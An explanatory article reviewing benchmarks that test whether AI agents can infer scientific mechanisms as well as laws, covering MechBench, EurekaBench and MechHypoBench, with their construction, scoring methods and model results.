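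*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests whether agents can plan such experiments. It lists catalytic mechanisms, each containing the two-step scheme above or a similar one. In one, the catalyst also decays by itself, and in another, the product deactivates the catalyst. Letting the catalyst stand before adding the substance would reveal the decay but not the deactivation by the product.

### How MechBench tests for a mechanism

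MechBench's agents can't run experiments. They receive fixed observations and some scientific background, and must submit both the law and the mechanism. 机器之心 describes how the Tsinghua team built the problems:

1. They chose 16 families of real mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science.
2. They made controlled mutations to each familiar mechanism, so that an agent couldn't simply recite a textbook.
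3. They eliminated the internal variables, as with ES above, and generated observations from the resulting law, along with an out-of-range test set.
4. They searched for rival mechanisms that were equally reasonable and gave the same observations, and removed the problems where they found one.

This produced 512 problems, of which 80 form a core set for closer analysis.

A mutation of the enzyme might let the complex bind a second molecule of S and become inactive. The law would change to v = Vmax·S/(K + S + S²/Ki), where Ki describes the second binding. With K = 5 and Ki = 20, the rate would peak at S = 10 and then fall. An agent could find this formula by fitting curves, but to recover the mechanism it would have to work out why too much S slows the reaction.

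The team marks the mechanisms using probes, which are questions about internal quantities that the law alone doesn't determine. For the enzyme, a probe might ask for the fraction of bound molecules that become product. The team can mark the answers automatically, without penalising an agent for describing the right mechanism in unusual terms.

Some probes may be easier than intended. 机器之心 gives the example of asking for a planet's acceleration towards the Sun. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, that acceleration is 4π²r/T², so Kepler's law and some geometry are enough to calculate it at any distance. Asking for the force would be a stricter test, because the force also depends on the planet's mass, which doesn't appear in Kepler's law.

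The screening in the fourth step is meant to keep the task fair. A problem that offered only steady rates and asked for the dissociation constant would have no right answer, so the team would have to remove it or supply another clue. For the remaining problems, the law and the background together should favour one mechanism. But the team can't check every possible rival, and an agent that proposes a reasonable one the team missed would fail the probes. Scientists could estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the failed mechanisms.

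### Results on the core set

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the coding agent Codex recovered 35.00% of the laws in the core set and 13.75% of the mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra recovered 72.50% and 47.50%. 机器之心 also gives the share of recovered laws for which each model got the mechanism wrong, 64.29% and 43.10%. From these percentages one can work out how the 80 problems divide:

| Recovered | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
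|---|---|---|
| Law and mechanism | 10 | 33 |
| Law only | 18 | 25 |
| Mechanism only | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 51 | 17 |

The third row is a little odd, since a correct mechanism implies the law. In those cases, presumably either the agent made a mistake deriving the formula from its mechanism, or the probes didn't detect a flaw in the mechanism.

机器之心 concludes that discovering the mechanism is fundamentally harder than finding the law. Both models found fewer mechanisms than laws, but GPT-6 Astra, the newer one, improved proportionally more on mechanisms. It found roughly twice as many laws as GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times as many mechanisms. The gap between its law and mechanism scores is larger than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at 25 points against 21, only because it found so many more laws.

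An agent might miss the mechanism because it never found the law. To check this, the team gave agents the correct law and asked only for the mechanism. GPT-5.6 Sol then recovered 36 mechanisms in the core set (45.00%), up from 11, and 49.02% of those in the full set. Not having the law therefore explains a little over a third of its 69 original failures in the core set, and it still failed in the other 44 cases when given the law. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better without being given the law than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it.

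Both scores fell as the number of mutations rose, and the mechanism score fell faster. Supplying the law did not prevent the decline. On problems with five mutations, GPT-6 Astra recovered 50.00% of the laws and 12.50% of the mechanisms.

Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which requires an agent to recover the whole mechanism. An agent that identified each of five changes correctly two times in three, independently of the others, would get all five right in about 13% of cases. The five-mutation result may also rest on few problems. Five optional mutations give 32 combinations per family, and the total of 512 problems is 16 × 32. If the team built the set that way, only 16 problems contain all five mutations, and GPT-6 Astra recovered eight of their laws and two of their mechanisms.

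Fixed observations also limit what the results show about scientific reasoning. A chemist who suspected that K was hiding two different quantities would run another experiment, but MechBench's agents can't. An ICML paper titled *Position* argues that when many incompatible mechanisms fit the same data, neither accurate prediction nor a coherent explanation is good evidence for any one of them. The paper also argues that language models make this more dangerous because they tend to collapse large sets of equivalent explanations. The best scientific answer would often be to list the mechanisms that still fit and name an experiment that would distinguish them, but MechBench excludes the problems where that answer would be right.

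### EurekaBench: prediction and insight

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run experiments on 26 research problems that scientists have only partly solved. The problems come from neuroscience, astrophysics, computer science, geophysics, plasma physics and chemistry. In most of them, a simulator replaces the laboratory. For example, an agent might investigate why models of heat transport predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. Each agent has up to 1,000 iterations and four hours, and submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions and a record of its experiments.

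Each submission gets three marks: a pass or fail on whether the mechanism respects basic assumptions of the field, the accuracy of the mechanism's predictions on withheld data, and the share of insight questions that can be answered from the mechanism. One of the 306 insight questions is whether the mechanism explains why Antarctic ice deforms differently under compression and extension. The human entry is the best published progress on each problem.

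| Solver | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems failed on basic assumptions, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

On average, the best two agents fell just short of human scientists in predictive accuracy, although the paper's abstract says the agents surpassed them. Geng and colleagues conclude that agents treat discovery as an optimisation task. They had told the agents that another scientist would judge the insights, so being unaware of the goal doesn't explain this behaviour. The agents also made only 55 to 206 calls on average, far below the iteration limit.

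### How far to trust the insight scores

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mark the insight questions. They read the submission, may run further experiments without changing the mechanism, and answer yes only if they can show in full how the insight follows. Both are among the seven models tested.

Automated judges can be reasonably reliable on related work. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an automated judge that checks the code and data behind studies of how neural networks work. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Judging insights about ice or plasma is a different task, so the rate of agreement may not be the same.

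Mistakes by the judges could create the gap between humans and agents only if those mistakes favoured one side. Random mistakes would make the reported gap smaller than the real one. If the judges gave the wrong verdict on one question in five, a true score of 83% would appear as 70%, and a true score of 15% as 29%.

The questions may favor the human baseline, because Geng and colleagues drew them partly from the findings of the scientists whose work serves as that baseline. An agent that found a different but valid insight would get no credit for it. The comparison is also between four hours of an agent's work and published research. These objections make the 40-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and the human baseline a poor measure of how much worse the agent reasons. They don't explain the agent's failures on basic assumptions, although the same judges mark the assumptions too, and a problem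 counts as failed if either judge objects.

Comparisons between agents are fairer because every agent faces the same questions and limits. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra predicted equally well, yet their insight scores differ by 13 points, so the insight score measures something that predictive accuracy doesn't. The gap could come from better understanding, or from explanations that are easier for a judge to follow.

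### Judging a mechanism by its consequences

In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) present MechHypoBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks. For each task, they took a mechanism from a published paper and used it to generate outcomes for the conditions in an unrelated real dataset. The agent studies some of these fixed observations and writes its hypothesis in ordinary language. The benchmark avoids asking a judge whether the explanation is good.

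A separate model then reads only the hypothesis and predicts what happens when one condition changes. In a catalyst task, for instance, it might predict whether the yield of one product rises, falls or stays the same when the concentration goes up but the catalyst's surface and pretreatment don't change. The score is the share of these predictions that match the true mechanism.

Xie and colleagues also had this model read descriptions of the true mechanism, descriptions of the wrong mechanism and blank hypotheses:

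| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mechanism from another task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Blank | 16.7% | 16.8% |

These checks show how much of a low score is due to the reader. A perfect verbal answer to a hard task would lose about 17 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 51. EurekaBench has no comparable check, because nobody yet has a complete mechanism for its problems. On hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored below a mechanism borrowed from another task, though Sonnet's score is somewhat too low because Xie and colleagues marked missing or invalid answers as blank.

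The test is coarser than MechBench's probes in that it requires only the direction of a change. Raising S speeds up both enzyme A and enzyme B, so a hypothesis that confused the two would lose no marks on that comparison.

In a further experiment on 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions, calculated from data the agents already had. Scores rose by 10 points for both GPT-5.6 Sol and a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Telling the agents to keep structured records of their own findings raised scores by only about two points. The agents had evidently missed useful patterns in the data, so their records couldn't include them.
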